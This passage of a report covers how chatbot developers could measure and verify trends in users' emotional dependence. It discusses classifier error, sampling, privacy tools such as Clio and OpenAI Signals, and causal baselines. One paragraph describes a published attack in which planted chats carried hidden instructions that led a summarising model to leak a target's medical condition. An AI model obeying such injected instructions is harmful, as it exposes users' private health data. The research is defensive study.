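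Constant error rates are a more natural assumption for emotional dependence, because the attachment comes first and leads people to write certain things. But a new model can change what attached people write, which could change the error rates. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar problem when one language model graded the answers of two others. The grader distinguished right from wrong answers much better for one model than for the other. In a test on biology questions, a correction that used the same error rates for both models gave the wrong winner with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring the grader's errors separately for each model and publishing them with the comparison. A chatbot developer would need to do the same for conversations before and after a mitigation, even if the classifier stayed the same.

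Sending more messages can also raise the share of users who are wrongly flagged. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 50,000, about 0.1% of harmless users who send 50 messages a week will be wrongly flagged at least once that week. If they start to send 100, that share doubles to 0.2%, and the apparent rate of dependence among users rises from 0.22% to 0.32% even though no more users have become dependent.

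### The missed cases are the hard part

Checking the users a classifier flagged takes little work. If clinicians review 400 of them and confirm 220, the precision is 55%, give or take five percentage points. Repeating this check at each date would reveal some of the false declines in the table above. If the harm halves, precision falls to 38%, because there are fewer true cases but the same number of wrong flags, whereas it rises to 71% if the false positive rate halves instead.

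But measuring precision can't reveal a loss of recall. If the classifier starts to miss half of the dependent users it used to catch, clinicians will find the same mix of flagged users as if the harm had halved. Detecting the loss requires looking for cases among the users the classifier did not flag, and in the example only 30 of those almost 100,000 users are cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 90 missed cases, clinicians would have to check about 26,000 randomly chosen unflagged users from each period.

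*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) shows how little a cheaper check can prove. The study covered 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental health support chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where four of the six authors work. A language model read each conversation four times, looking for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Clinicians then read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing how the model had labelled them. They found six cases, all of which the model had flagged. The model had also flagged five of the other 594 conversations.

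Recall in this test was 100%, but with only six cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 100%. If the true recall is near 54%, the classifier misses almost half of the conversations it should detect.

If a random sample of n conversations contains no cases that the classifier missed, the 95% upper limit on the share of such cases is about 3 ÷ n (the rule of three). For 600 conversations, the limit is 0.5%. That is more than three times OpenAI's figure of 0.15% for emotional reliance, so a check of this size could find no missed cases even if the classifier missed every dependent user. Stamatis and colleagues applied the rule to a different failure, in which a person at risk receives no crisis resources, and they acknowledge that their sample could have missed rarer failures.

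Their test was easier than one for emotional dependence on a general chatbot would be, because 1% of the sampled conversations contained a case. At a rate of 0.15%, a random sample of 600 would contain about one case, and often none. False positives would also matter more. The model wrongly flagged five of 594 harmless conversations, a false positive rate of 0.84%. If a developer used a model with that false positive rate and perfect recall to measure a harm with a true rate of 0.15%, the developer would report about 1%, nearly seven times the true rate.

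The study also shows how a change in the counting rule can exaggerate a decline. In September 2025 the researchers counted a conversation as flagged if the model flagged it in at least one of four readings, and got 576 out of 10,000. Clinicians couldn't keep up with so many, so for the December conversations the researchers required at least three of the four, and got 224. The totals fell by 61%. Under the December rule, the September total would have been 258, so the like-for-like fall is 13%, which is small enough to be chance. Stamatis and colleagues did not present the totals as a trend, but a company might do so on a public dashboard.

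Even experts miss cases. In one conversation with Ash, a user invented a code of shapes, symbols and colours for self-harm and different levels of suicidal risk. The chatbot interpreted the code correctly, but a separate safety classifier did not flag the user's later messages, which were written only in symbols. A clinician who read just those messages could easily miss the risk too. When two people independently reviewed 80 conversations for *Catching One in Five*, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, mostly because one overlooked real defects that the other caught. A gold set labelled by one person will probably make a classifier's recall look better than it is.

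### Sampling in two stages

A developer can use two-stage sampling to find missed cases with fewer labels. A classifier first scores every user, and experts then label a sample drawn more heavily from users with high scores, where missed cases are most likely. The developer weights the results to account for the uneven sampling, as Pinterest does.

Using a classifier's scores to choose which items to label can greatly reduce the number of labels needed when the scores are informative. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) tested a method that divides items into groups and, within each group, chooses more of those the classifier is likely to have got wrong. For an image classifier that misread about 1% of handwritten digits, 100 labels chosen this way gave an error estimate as precise as about 900 random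 ones. The gains were much smaller on some other datasets, and on one dataset, choosing by score alone, without groups, did better.

*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) used a similar approach to estimate recall. The researchers sorted passages from a central bank's conversations with businesses into ten groups and took 60 from each. Over 1,000 repetitions, the recall estimates averaged about 95%, as they did with random samples, but their spread fell from 0.034 to 0.014.

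When a harm is as rare as emotional dependence, it remains hard to estimate how many cases are among the users with low scores. In the running example, 30 dependent users are among the 99,780 whom the classifier didn't flag. Suppose that 25 of them are among the 2,000 with the highest scores. Experts can review all 2,000 and find those 25. They then review a random 2,000 of the remaining 97,780 and find no dependent users. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the rate of dependence in this group is 0.15%, or almost 150 people, which is about the total number of dependent users in the example. To lower the limit to ten people, the experts would have to review about 29,000 users. If they found one dependent user in the random 2,000, that person would count as 49 people in the estimate.

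Two-stage sampling therefore works best for cases that the classifier narrowly missed. It does little to find dependence that the classifier doesn't recognise at all, as when a man talks to a chatbot about chess for six hours a night and never says anything affectionate.

### Combining expert and machine labels

Prediction-powered inference is a newer way to combine a few expert labels with a large number of machine labels. The classifier labels a huge sample, experts label a small random part of it, and the developer uses the difference between them to correct the total:

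estimated rate = classifier's rate in the large sample + (experts' rate − classifier's rate) in the small sample

Suppose a classifier flags 0.22% of a million users. Experts read the conversations of 50,000 of those users, chosen at random, and find that 75 are dependent, whereas the classifier flagged 110. The classifier's count is too high by 35 in 50,000, or 0.07%, so the developer subtracts 0.07% from 0.22% and estimates a rate of 0.15%. The developer doesn't need to work out recall and the false positive rate separately. If the developer draws a new random sample for the experts at each date, the estimate will be right on average even if the classifier's errors change between dates. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) gives estimating the prevalence of a disease in a large group of patients as a typical use of this method.

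*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares prediction-powered inference with the Rogan–Gladen correction, using the same expert labels for both. Prediction-powered inference provably gives less variable estimates in large samples, and it also did better in the paper's simulations. A tuned version does better still by giving the classifier's labels less weight when they are less reliable. The tuned version also worked better for comparing two models in Fiedler's simulations, because it uses separate expert labels for each model.

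The number of expert labels the method saves depends on how closely the classifier agrees with the experts. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) derives a rule of thumb that the fraction of labels saved is about equal to R², the share of the variation in the experts' labels that the classifier's labels account for. An R² of 0.5 halves the number of labels needed. For a rare harm, the paper's formulas imply that R² is roughly recall multiplied by precision. In the running example that is 0.80 × 0.55, or 0.44.

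By their formula for comparing two groups, a developer with this classifier would need expert labels for about 137,000 users in each period to detect a 20% fall, compared with 235,000 without the classifier. If the classifier's false positive rate fell from 0.1% to 0.01%, the developer would need labels for about 63,000, which is still far more than the 600 conversations that clinicians read for the study of Ash.

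Much smaller samples are enough to measure something common, so published successes can mislead about rare harms. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) tested prediction-powered inference in simulations with 50 true labels. The method's estimates were off by no more than one percentage point on average, while majority votes of repeated machine labels gave biased results in every setting. But the 95% intervals were 19 to 43 percentage points wide, and an average error of one point would be several times the rate of emotional reliance that OpenAI reported.

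*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a method whose margins of error stay valid however often an analyst checks the results, which would suit a developer that updates its figures every month. In a test on news headlines, 55% of which were misinformation, the method needed 616 human labels to estimate that share to within a range of ten percentage points, compared with 742 for the best alternative. For a harm that affects 0.15% of users, that range would be too wide to be useful. A developer would have to combine such methods with two-stage sampling to keep the number of expert labels manageable, since each label requires someone to read a user's private conversations.

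## What do privacy protections allow to be measured and published?

Privacy rules can limit who reads conversations, how long the company keeps them, whether it may link conversations from the same person, and how much its published totals reveal. Each limit affects a dependence rate differently.

### Reading, keeping and linking

If nobody may read conversations, a developer can count what its classifier flags but can't find out how often the classifier is wrong. Anthropic had this problem in 2026, when it let research groups from Stanford, Oxford and the non-profit METR each design a study of about 250,000 conversations with Claude. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers received only totals and summaries. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) explains that a badly worded question can produce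 misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. The groups first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on the conversations with Claude. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions for this reason, according to its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026).

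A developer that deletes conversations after a month and starts measuring dependence in October can't find out what the rate was in June, so it has no earlier baseline. Keeping only the old labels doesn't solve this, because the developer can't run a better classifier on deleted text. Short retention is why Anthropic had to base its year-long trend on conversations that users had rated. In 2025 it extended retention to five years for users who don't opt out of having their chats used for training, as Field reports in *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts*. That should make future baselines easier to measure, but only for those users.

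If a developer is banned from linking a person's conversations, it can't see patterns across them. It can't distinguish one man who talks to the chatbot on ten evenings from ten men who each talk to it once, and it can't measure incidence, the rate of new cases.

Researchers can link survey answers to chats without reading the chats. Phang and colleagues used a user identifier to connect the answers with labels from automated classifiers, and no person reviewed the conversations. Anthropic is more restrictive with Clio, the tool it uses to study how people use Claude. In *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, Anthropic promises that Clio never analyses a specific individual's behaviour. The privacy assessment for the 2026 studies also relied on each study drawing its own random sample. Anthropic wrote that it would have to reconsider if it ever supported research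 that follows people over time, as research on dependence must.

### How Clio works

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, in *Clio*, describe a system that summarises large numbers of conversations without showing them to the analyst. Anthropic now calls it Anthropic Insights. It works in five steps:

1. A small language model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details.
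2. Software groups conversations whose answers have similar meanings.
3. Clio drops groups that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger model writes a title and a short summary for each remaining group, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the summaries and removes any that could identify a person or a small organisation.

In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the originals contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the individual summaries and none of the group summaries. A language model made these judgements, and it had been right 98% of the time on a separate set of test examples.

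Clio is fairly accurate at identifying what people talk about. Tamkin and colleagues generated almost 20,000 artificial conversations on known subjects, and Clio assigned 94% of them to the right category. On a similar set about worrying subjects, such as making illegal drugs, it got 84% right. People who checked 200 real conversations judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the failures were long conversations on several subjects, where the summary left some out. Such a summary could easily miss a woman who mentions, halfway through two hours of work on her tax return, that she has stopped talking to anyone else.

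These tests don't show that Clio can measure dependence. Anthropic warns that the original tests did not cover questions about users' emotional state, and that Clio's groups can't support strong claims about how common a harm is. If a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even where there is none. The instructions for writing summaries also favour clear descriptions of harm, so a group's title may sound worse than most of the conversations in it. Two runs on the same conversations also produce different groups.

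Minimum group sizes are especially likely to hide rare harms. Suppose 80 of 100,000 conversations show severe attachment, and Clio drops groups of fewer than 50. If 30 of the 80 are about being married to the chatbot, 30 are about grief and 20 are about loneliness at night, all three groups could disappear or be merged into broader ones. A classifier with a fixed label for severe attachment would count all 80. Anthropic recommends fixed categories for measuring prevalence, and Sharma and colleagues used them to measure rates of attachment and reliance.

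Written summaries can also leak private details. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio that they ran themselves. Their attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, and planted fake chats that resembled the target's. These contained hidden instructions for the summarising model to repeat private details. The attack revealed the target's disease in up to 65% of artificial medical chats, and when it named a disease, it was almost never wrong.

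Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because it doesn't announce which weeks a study covers until afterwards and the fake chats would have to be selected in random sampling. It also gave specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the summaries, and they could not. Annamalai and colleagues object that a researcher, or a researcher's acquaintance, could know a study's design in advance, and say the audit did not consider this. Google researchers have built an alternative to Clio in which the summarising model gets only keywords that many conversations share (Knop and Liu, *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, 2025).

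A developer can publish a dependence rate using only counts, which avoids the privacy risk of written summaries. But counts can also reveal information about individual conversations. Anthropic gives the example of a group of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% show medium frustration. Even if the company withholds the high-frustration figure, anyone can work out that exactly one conversation falls in that category.

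### OpenAI Signals and its noise

OpenAI uses a method for protecting counts in Signals, a regular public series on who uses ChatGPT and for what. OpenAI (2026) launched Signals in February with data from July 2024 to December 2025 and promised quarterly updates. The latest release, *Signals individual data* (2026), extends the data to September 2026. It covers only personal accounts, and OpenAI publishes figures on organisations separately.

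According to the documentation for the first release, OpenAI uses a language model to classify 100,000 messages from adults each month. Software removes identifying details first, and no researcher reads the messages. The classifier has a label for relationships and personal reflection, but the public files combine it with greetings, small talk and role-play under "self-expression". There is no category for emotional dependence.

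OpenAI then adds random noise to the counts to achieve differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one message can affect the published figures. Adding or removing one message can change the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, apart from a very small probability of failure. OpenAI uses an epsilon of 2, which gives a factor of about 7.4.

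Google chose a much stricter setting for a study of 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) kept the total epsilon to at most 0.04, which limits the factor for any one conversation to 1.04. The noise made it impossible to compare precisely how people worded their requests.

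The amount of noise depends on how much one message can affect the results. In Signals, a message can count in up to 21 breakdowns, such as topic by month or age by topic, with a weight of up to 1.5 in each. OpenAI combines these into a single measure of sensitivity:

sensitivity = √(21 × 1.5²) ≈ 6.87

OpenAI can add less noise because it samples so few messages that any particular one is probably not in the data at all. If s is the share of messages sampled, it can calculate the noise with a larger epsilon:

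adjusted ε = ln(1 + (e^ε − 1) ÷ s)

United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* implies about 75 billion messages a month, so OpenAI samples about one in 750,000. At that rate, the adjusted epsilon is about 15.4, and OpenAI's formula gives noise with a standard deviation of about 2.4 messages.

Suppose OpenAI added emotional dependence to Signals and 0.03% of messages showed signs of it. The sample would contain about 30 such messages.

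| Source of error | Standard deviation | 95% margin on 30 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling alone | 5.5 messages | ±36% |
| Sampling and Signals' noise | 6.0 messages | ±39% |
| Sampling and the noise needed without the sampling adjustment | about 15 messages | nearly ±100% |

Privacy noise would therefore make the estimate only slightly worse. The main problem is the sample size, and a larger sample would reduce both kinds of error relative to the number of cases. A sample of 1.2 million messages a month, enough to detect a fall of 20%, would contain more than 350 cases, with a sampling error of about 19 messages and privacy noise of only about 3. OpenAI would also have to change how it rounds, because Signals gives shares to three decimal places and 0.03% (0.0003) would appear as 0.000.

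### Protecting a whole person

A privacy guarantee for single messages is weak for someone who sends hundreds of them. Under the general rule for differential privacy, epsilon grows in proportion to the number of messages the guarantee covers. For a user who sends 300 messages a month, an epsilon of 2 becomes 600, and a factor of e^600 guarantees nothing. That user is still quite safe in Signals, because the chance that OpenAI samples any of the 300 messages in a given month is about 1 in 2,500. But a study of dependence would not have this protection, because it has to examine whole accounts rather than isolated messages.

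A developer can instead guarantee that the figures would be almost as likely without any one user. What this costs depends on what it counts. Suppose it examines 10,000 accounts for a month and finds 15 dependent users, who each send 60 messages that show signs of dependence. One common kind of noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 times the most that one person can add to the count, divided by epsilon. With an epsilon of 1, the results are:

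| What the developer counts | True count | Most one person can add | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent users | 15 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Flagged messages, up to 300 per person | 900 | 300 | about 420 |
| Flagged messages, up to 10 per person | 150 | 10 | 14 |

The noise added to protect privacy barely affects a count of users, because it is much smaller than the sampling error of about 4 users. A count of messages needs much more noise unless the developer caps how many each person can contribute. Google uses such caps in a system for analysing speech transcripts (Tandon, 2026). However, a cap can hide an improvement in dependence. If a mitigation halved each person's flagged messages from 60 to 30, the capped total would still be 150.

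Each new figure published from the same data weakens the privacy protection. As Knop and Liu explain, two analyses of the same data that each have an epsilon of 1 have a combined epsilon of 2. A developer that published a rate every month for two years and wanted to keep the total at 1 would need 24 times as much noise in each figure. With 235,000 users and about 353 dependent ones, the margin of error would grow from 10% to about 22%. The developer could compensate by running its classifier on more users, because the noise stays the same size while the count grows. Separate figures for small groups, such as people over 65 who use voice mode, would be less precise because the same noise is larger relative to a smaller count.

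### Health data and people who opt out

The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, prohibits companies from processing data about a person's health, including mental health, unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent and, with safeguards, research and statistics that EU or national law provides for. The law applies whether a person or software analyzes the data, so a classifier that marks a user as suicidal is almost certainly processing health data. Emotional dependence is a less clear case because it is not an official diagnosis, but a cautious developer would probably treat data about it as health data.

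Some American states have similar rules. Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 expressly covers health information that a company infers with algorithms or machine learning. It generally requires consent unless the company needs the information to provide something the person asked for. People can sue under the Washington law, but not under a similar law in Nevada.

All of these laws allow a developer to publish an anonymous total. The legal risk comes earlier, when the developer labels individual people. A developer could avoid that risk by leaving users in Europe or Washington out of the sample, but its rate would apply only to the remaining users.

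Users can also remove themselves from Signals by opting out of having their data used for training, and it leaves out those who give their age as under 18. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) found that OpenAI and Microsoft offered a way to opt out, while Google and Meta described no clear route. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), a small study of students, three said they had used temporary chats to protect sensitive information, two said they had deleted their chat histories and two said they had opted out of training.

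People who confide in a chatbot have more reason than most to do these things, and this can distort a trend. Suppose 150 of a chatbot's 100,000 users are dependent, and 30,000 users opt out, including 45 of the dependent ones. The rate among the remaining users is still 0.15%. Then a news story about leaked chats leads another 45 dependent users to opt out, and hardly anyone else. The measured rate drops to about 0.09%, a fall of more than 40%, although the same 150 people are still dependent. A developer should therefore publish what share of users its sample excludes and whether that share has changed.

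### Is it intrusive to look for distress?

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that some users may find a system like Clio invasive and trust chatbots less because of it. This objection is stronger when the system measures emotional dependence than when it measures spreadsheet use. Someone may tell a chatbot about their loneliness because no person is listening, and may feel watched on learning that software rates how lonely they sound. If they then confide less, the measured rate of dependence will fall.

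Developers already scan conversations for signs of danger so that they can suggest a crisis line or alert a parent. Counting the results adds little intrusion if the software then deletes each person's label. Keeping a record that someone is emotionally dependent is much worse, because it could leak or the company could use it to sell them things. The same tool can be used with or without privacy protections. Anthropic's Clio normally reports only on groups above a minimum size, but when Anthropic uses it to find people who break its rules, it removes that minimum and lets a few authorised staff trace results to accounts.

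Deleting the labels has a cost, however, because the developer then can't measure incidence or recovery.

### Secure environments and consenting panels

A secure environment can link people's conversations without exposing them. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes one that Google built for its Recorder app, which transcribes speech on Pixel phones. The phone encrypts each transcript, and only an approved program running on protected hardware can decrypt it. The program uses a language model to answer a question about the transcript, such as what kind of recording it is. It then totals the answers, adds noise that protects each user with an epsilon of 1, and releases only the noisy results. Google has published the code so that outsiders can check what the program does. The system uses transcripts only from people who have turned on a setting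 to help improve the product.

A chatbot developer could use the same design to combine several months of each person's conversations, label whether the person shows a pattern of dependence, and release only the number of people who do. The protection would be weaker than in Recorder, because the developer usually has the original chats on its own servers. The hardware would control what the measuring program does with the chats, but not what employees could do with them elsewhere. It also can't show whether the program's labels are right.

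For that, the developer needs people who agree to let experts read their conversations. Many seem willing. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) used 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of donated histories from the same countries, software removed names and contact details on participants' devices before upload, and participants could withdraw later. The researchers acknowledge that no automatic method reliably removes everything identifying, such as descriptions of workplaces, life events and other people. The people whom participants mention have not agreed to share their information.

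Anthropic already has part of what a panel would need. It interviews Claude users about AI and tells them it may combine their answers with summaries of their Claude use and compare their interviews over time.

The two approaches work best together. Experts could read the panel's conversations to estimate the classifier's error rates, and the developer could then run the classifier on everyone inside the secure environment and correct the total. The correction assumes the classifier works equally well on people who refused to join the panel. Suppose it catches 80% of dependent panel members, who are open about their feelings, but only 50% of dependent users elsewhere. Even with no false positives, the developer would report a rate of about 0.09% when the true rate was 0.15%. And if users in general became more guarded while the panel did not, the corrected rate would fall even if nobody had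 recovered.

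## How could a developer show that a fall is real and that its mitigation caused it?

A developer that credits a mitigation with reducing emotional dependence is comparing the rate it measured with the mitigation to the rate it would have measured without it. Nobody can observe the rate without the mitigation, because the same users can't both receive a change and not receive it, so the developer has to estimate it from a baseline.

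### Four possible baselines

| Baseline | What it can show | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The same product before the change | Whether the rate has moved | Everything else that changed in the meantime |
| Current users who don't have the change | What the change did, if chance decided who got it | Differences between the groups, if users or the developer decided |
| Similar products | Whether the rate moved across the whole market | Different users, definitions and classifiers |
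| The general population | Whether a problem became rarer everywhere | Chatbot users differ from other people |

The general population is a useful baseline for suicidal intent, which many people have for reasons unrelated to chatbots. If signs of it became 10% rarer among ChatGPT users in a year when suicidal thoughts also became 10% rarer nationally, OpenAI would have little reason to think its own changes caused the fall. This baseline is much less useful for emotional dependence, since people who never use a chatbot can't depend on one, so a similar product would be a better comparison. If dependence fell by the same proportion among users of ChatGPT and Claude, a change to ChatGPT alone would be an unlikely cause. The two companies would have to use the same definitions, which they could do by using the grading instructions that Anthropic published.

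Developers have mostly compared a product with its own past. At most, this comparison can show that a rate has changed, and only if the developer measured the same thing both times.

### Keeping the series comparable

The simplest rule is to leave the definition and the classifier alone. Few developers could follow it for long, because experts refine definitions and better classifiers become available. When something has to change, the developer can run the old and new versions side by side on the same conversations. Suppose it replaces its classifier over the summer and gets these rates:

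| | Spring conversations | Autumn conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Old classifier | 0.22% | 0.21% |
| New classifier | 0.16% | 0.15% |

If the developer published only the old classifier's figure for spring and the new one's for autumn, dependence would seem to have fallen by almost a third, from 0.22% to 0.15%. Using the same classifier at both dates shows a fall of about 5% or 6%, whichever classifier is used. If the two classifiers showed different trends as well as different levels, users' wording had probably changed in a way that affected one classifier more than the other. Experts would then have to read conversations that the classifiers labelled differently.

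To get the new classifier's figure for spring, the developer needs stored conversations from spring, perhaps from a small sample of users who agreed to the storage. A developer that kept no spring conversations can still run the old classifier on autumn conversations, if it kept that classifier.

Pinterest does much of this already. For every daily run, it records the sampled posts and the versions of the model, instructions and policy used for each label. Dobi and colleagues recommend keeping the same version of the labelling model where possible and relabelling old samples from time to time. They found a double-digit spread in recall between language models, so a routine upgrade could easily change the measured rate. When Pinterest replaces the model that supplies its risk scores, it calculates prevalence with both versions and checks that the results agree within sampling error. Meta published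 no such comparison when changes in reviewer training affected its rates.

### Did OpenAI Signals revise its trends?

Signals, OpenAI's public series on how people use ChatGPT, has a longer record than any harm rate published for a chatbot, and its method has already changed. The latest version, released on 26 October 2026, shows different trends from *How People Use ChatGPT*, the 2025 paper by OpenAI and academic economists (not the study of donated chats mentioned earlier, which has the same title).

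According to The Decoder, the paper found that 53% of messages were unrelated to work in June 2024 and 73% in June 2025. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, went through all the files in the new Signals release. In those files, work-related messages fell from 51.6% in July 2024 to 32.2% in September 2026, so the share unrelated to work rose from 48.4% to 67.8%. Both series rise, but comparing the paper's last figure with the newest one from Signals would make non-work use appear to have fallen by five points in fifteen months.

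The figures for information-seeking have the same problem. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study*, citing the paper, reported that information-seeking had grown from 14% to 24% of use in a year. A year later, Southern's *ChatGPT Data* (2026) put the share at about one message in five and noted that the increase was smaller than in earlier data.

The most likely reason is that OpenAI changed its sampling for the first version of Signals in February. The paper had sampled conversations and picked one message from each, whereas Signals samples from all messages. OpenAI acknowledged in *Download data and methodology* that this caused "some variations in reported shares", but didn't give their size. If 90 people each send two messages to look up a fact, and ten people each send 30 messages while writing a letter, looking things up accounts for 90% of the conversations but only 38% of the messages.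 A similar switch could greatly change a dependence rate, because one attached person may send a hundred messages in an evening.

OpenAI handled some of this well. It kept the classifier's instructions from the paper, and readers can compare the two series because they cover some of the same months. For the October release, it also recalculated old months instead of just adding new ones, drawing a million messages from every month back to July 2024, compared with 100,000 in the first version. However, the download page for Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues' *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (2026) doesn't list revisions and refers readers to a data dictionary for the method.

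Recalculating old months can also introduce an error, because Signals leaves out people who have deleted their accounts. Suppose 150 of a chatbot's 100,000 users are dependent in spring. Over the summer, 50 of them delete their accounts, hardly anyone else does, and the other 100 stay dependent. If the developer measured the rate in spring and again in autumn, it would report a fall from 0.15% to 0.10%. If it waited until autumn to sample the spring conversations, it would find 0.10% at both dates, and with either method it wouldn't know what happened to the 50 people who left.

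### When the mix of users changes

A composition change is a shift in who uses a product, or for what, that moves the overall rate even if no group's rate has changed. Suppose that 5% of a chatbot's users are heavy users, of whom 2% are dependent, and that the rate among everyone else is 0.05%:

overall rate = 5% × 2% + 95% × 0.05% = 0.148%

Then many occasional users join, and heavy users shrink to 3% of the total:

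overall rate = 3% × 2% + 97% × 0.05% = 0.109%

The rate has fallen by 26%, although neither group is better off. If the chatbot started with 100,000 users and all 5,000 heavy users stayed, the number of dependent people has risen from about 148 to about 181.

Standardising removes this effect. The developer calculates the rate in each group separately, then combines the rates using the same fixed mix at every date:

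standardised rate = sum over groups of (fixed share of users × current rate in the group)

If the share of heavy users is held at 5%, the standardised rate stays at 0.148%. If a mitigation had also cut the rate among heavy users from 2% to 1.6%, the unadjusted rate would have fallen by 35% and the standardised rate by 14%.

ChatGPT's mix of users has changed enough that it could affect the measured rate of emotional dependence. By Rijo's count, adults aged 18 to 24 sent 39.3% of messages in July 2024 and 30.6% in September 2026. The share from people with typically feminine names rose from 42.2% to 51.8% over the same period. If 0.05% of messages from the youngest adults and 0.02% of messages from everyone else showed signs of dependence, the shift in age alone would have lowered the overall rate by 8%.

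How long people have had their accounts could also affect the rate of dependence. OpenAI found that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first. If dependence also builds up over months, the overall rate could rise just because fewer new people were joining and the average account was getting older. The developer could check this by comparing people who joined in different months, each measured the same length of time after signing up.

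Standardising can also hide a real improvement. If break reminders make heavy users less dependent by turning them into light users, holding the share of heavy users at 5% hides part of that benefit. The groups should therefore be based on something the mitigation can't affect, such as age or how much each person used the chatbot in the month before the mitigation started. Standardising adjusts only for differences that the developer has measured. If the developer standardises by age, for example, a wave of recently bereaved users with the same mix of ages would still raise the rate.

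### Holding a change back at random

The most convincing baseline is a holdout, a randomly chosen group of users who do not receive the mitigation. Random selection means they should start out with about the same ages, habits and troubles as the users who do receive it. Exams, holidays, news stories and other product updates then affect both groups. The comparison still assumes that users in one group don't influence those in the other, and that the developer measures both groups equally well.

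By the earlier calculation, a developer with perfect labels would need about 235,000 users in each group to detect a 20% fall from a rate of 0.15%. Each group would be about 0.03% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

A staggered release gives everyone the change eventually. The developer might divide users into three groups at random and give them the change in January, March and May. In February, the second and third groups show what would have happened to the first without the change. This adds little work, since developers often release features gradually anyway. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), for example, described a feature for switching between accounts as "rolling out" on 30 October.

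A staggered release gives a fair comparison only if the order in which groups get the change is random. A developer that starts with paying subscribers, or with one country, will confuse the effect of the change with the differences between those users and others. A staggered release also can't measure effects that take longer to appear than the release takes to finish, because once the last group has the change, no users are left without it for comparison.

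### Is it wrong to withhold a safety change?

The main objection to a holdout is that the developer knowingly leaves some people with a product it considers less safe. In the example above, the holdout would contain about 353 dependent people. If the mitigation prevents a fifth of cases, about 70 of them would not have been dependent had they received it. People in the holdout also may not know they are part of a test.

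But the developer doesn't yet know whether the mitigation helps. A model that becomes less warm when someone confides in it might make a lonely person feel rejected. Without a comparison, the developer could give a useless or harmful change to hundreds of millions of people and never find out. This is a strong argument for testing break reminders or a less affectionate tone, whose effects are uncertain. It is a weak argument for withholding a fix from some users when a model gives suicidal people instructions for killing themselves. The developer should fix that fault for everyone at once, and if it wants an experiment, it can compare two improved versions.

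A shorter test would also withhold the change for less time, but dependence may take months to respond. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) tested whether early results can predict later ones, using 200 Netflix experiments to compare predictions from two weeks of data with results measured after two months. The two agreed about statistical significance roughly 95% of the time, probably because most changes had no clear effect either way. When the prediction favoured a change, the two-month result confirmed it 79% of the time. The predictions found only 65% of the changes that the two-month results would have supported. Netflix is a video service, and nobody has shown that two weeks of chats can predict whether someone will be dependent in six months, so a developer would first have to run some long experiments.

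### When chance did not decide

A developer that has already released a mitigation to everyone can still use an interrupted time series. The developer measures the rate for many months before the change, extends that trend forward, and compares later rates with the extended trend. Suppose the rate was 0.180% in January and fell by 0.005 points each month to 0.155% in June. The developer releases a mitigation in July, and by December the rate is 0.125%. The rate fell 19% from June to December, but the earlier trend, extended to December, also reaches 0.125%, so there is no sign that the mitigation did anything.

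This method assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else relevant changed at the same time. ChatGPT changes too often for the second assumption to be safe. For example, OpenAI raised the usage limits on some subscriptions the day before it introduced account switching. Anthropic had the same problem with the rise in its rated conversations, which roughly coincided with new models but had several other possible explanations.

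Difference-in-differences adds a group that did not get the change:

effect = (change in the group with the mitigation) − (change in the group without it)

Suppose a developer adds break reminders to its phone app but not to its website. Over the next three months, the rate of emotional dependence falls from 0.16% to 0.12% among app users and from 0.14% to 0.13% among website users. Without the reminders, the app rate would presumably also have fallen by 0.01 percentage points, to 0.15%. The reminders therefore reduced it by an estimated 0.03 points, or 20%. Comparing app users only before and after the change would put the reduction at 25%.

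The groups can differ at the start, but the method assumes that their rates would have moved in parallel without the change. The developer can check whether the rates moved in parallel in earlier months. If they did, the assumption is more plausible but still unproven. The comparison also fails if people switch groups. For example, an attached user who dislikes the reminders may open the website instead.

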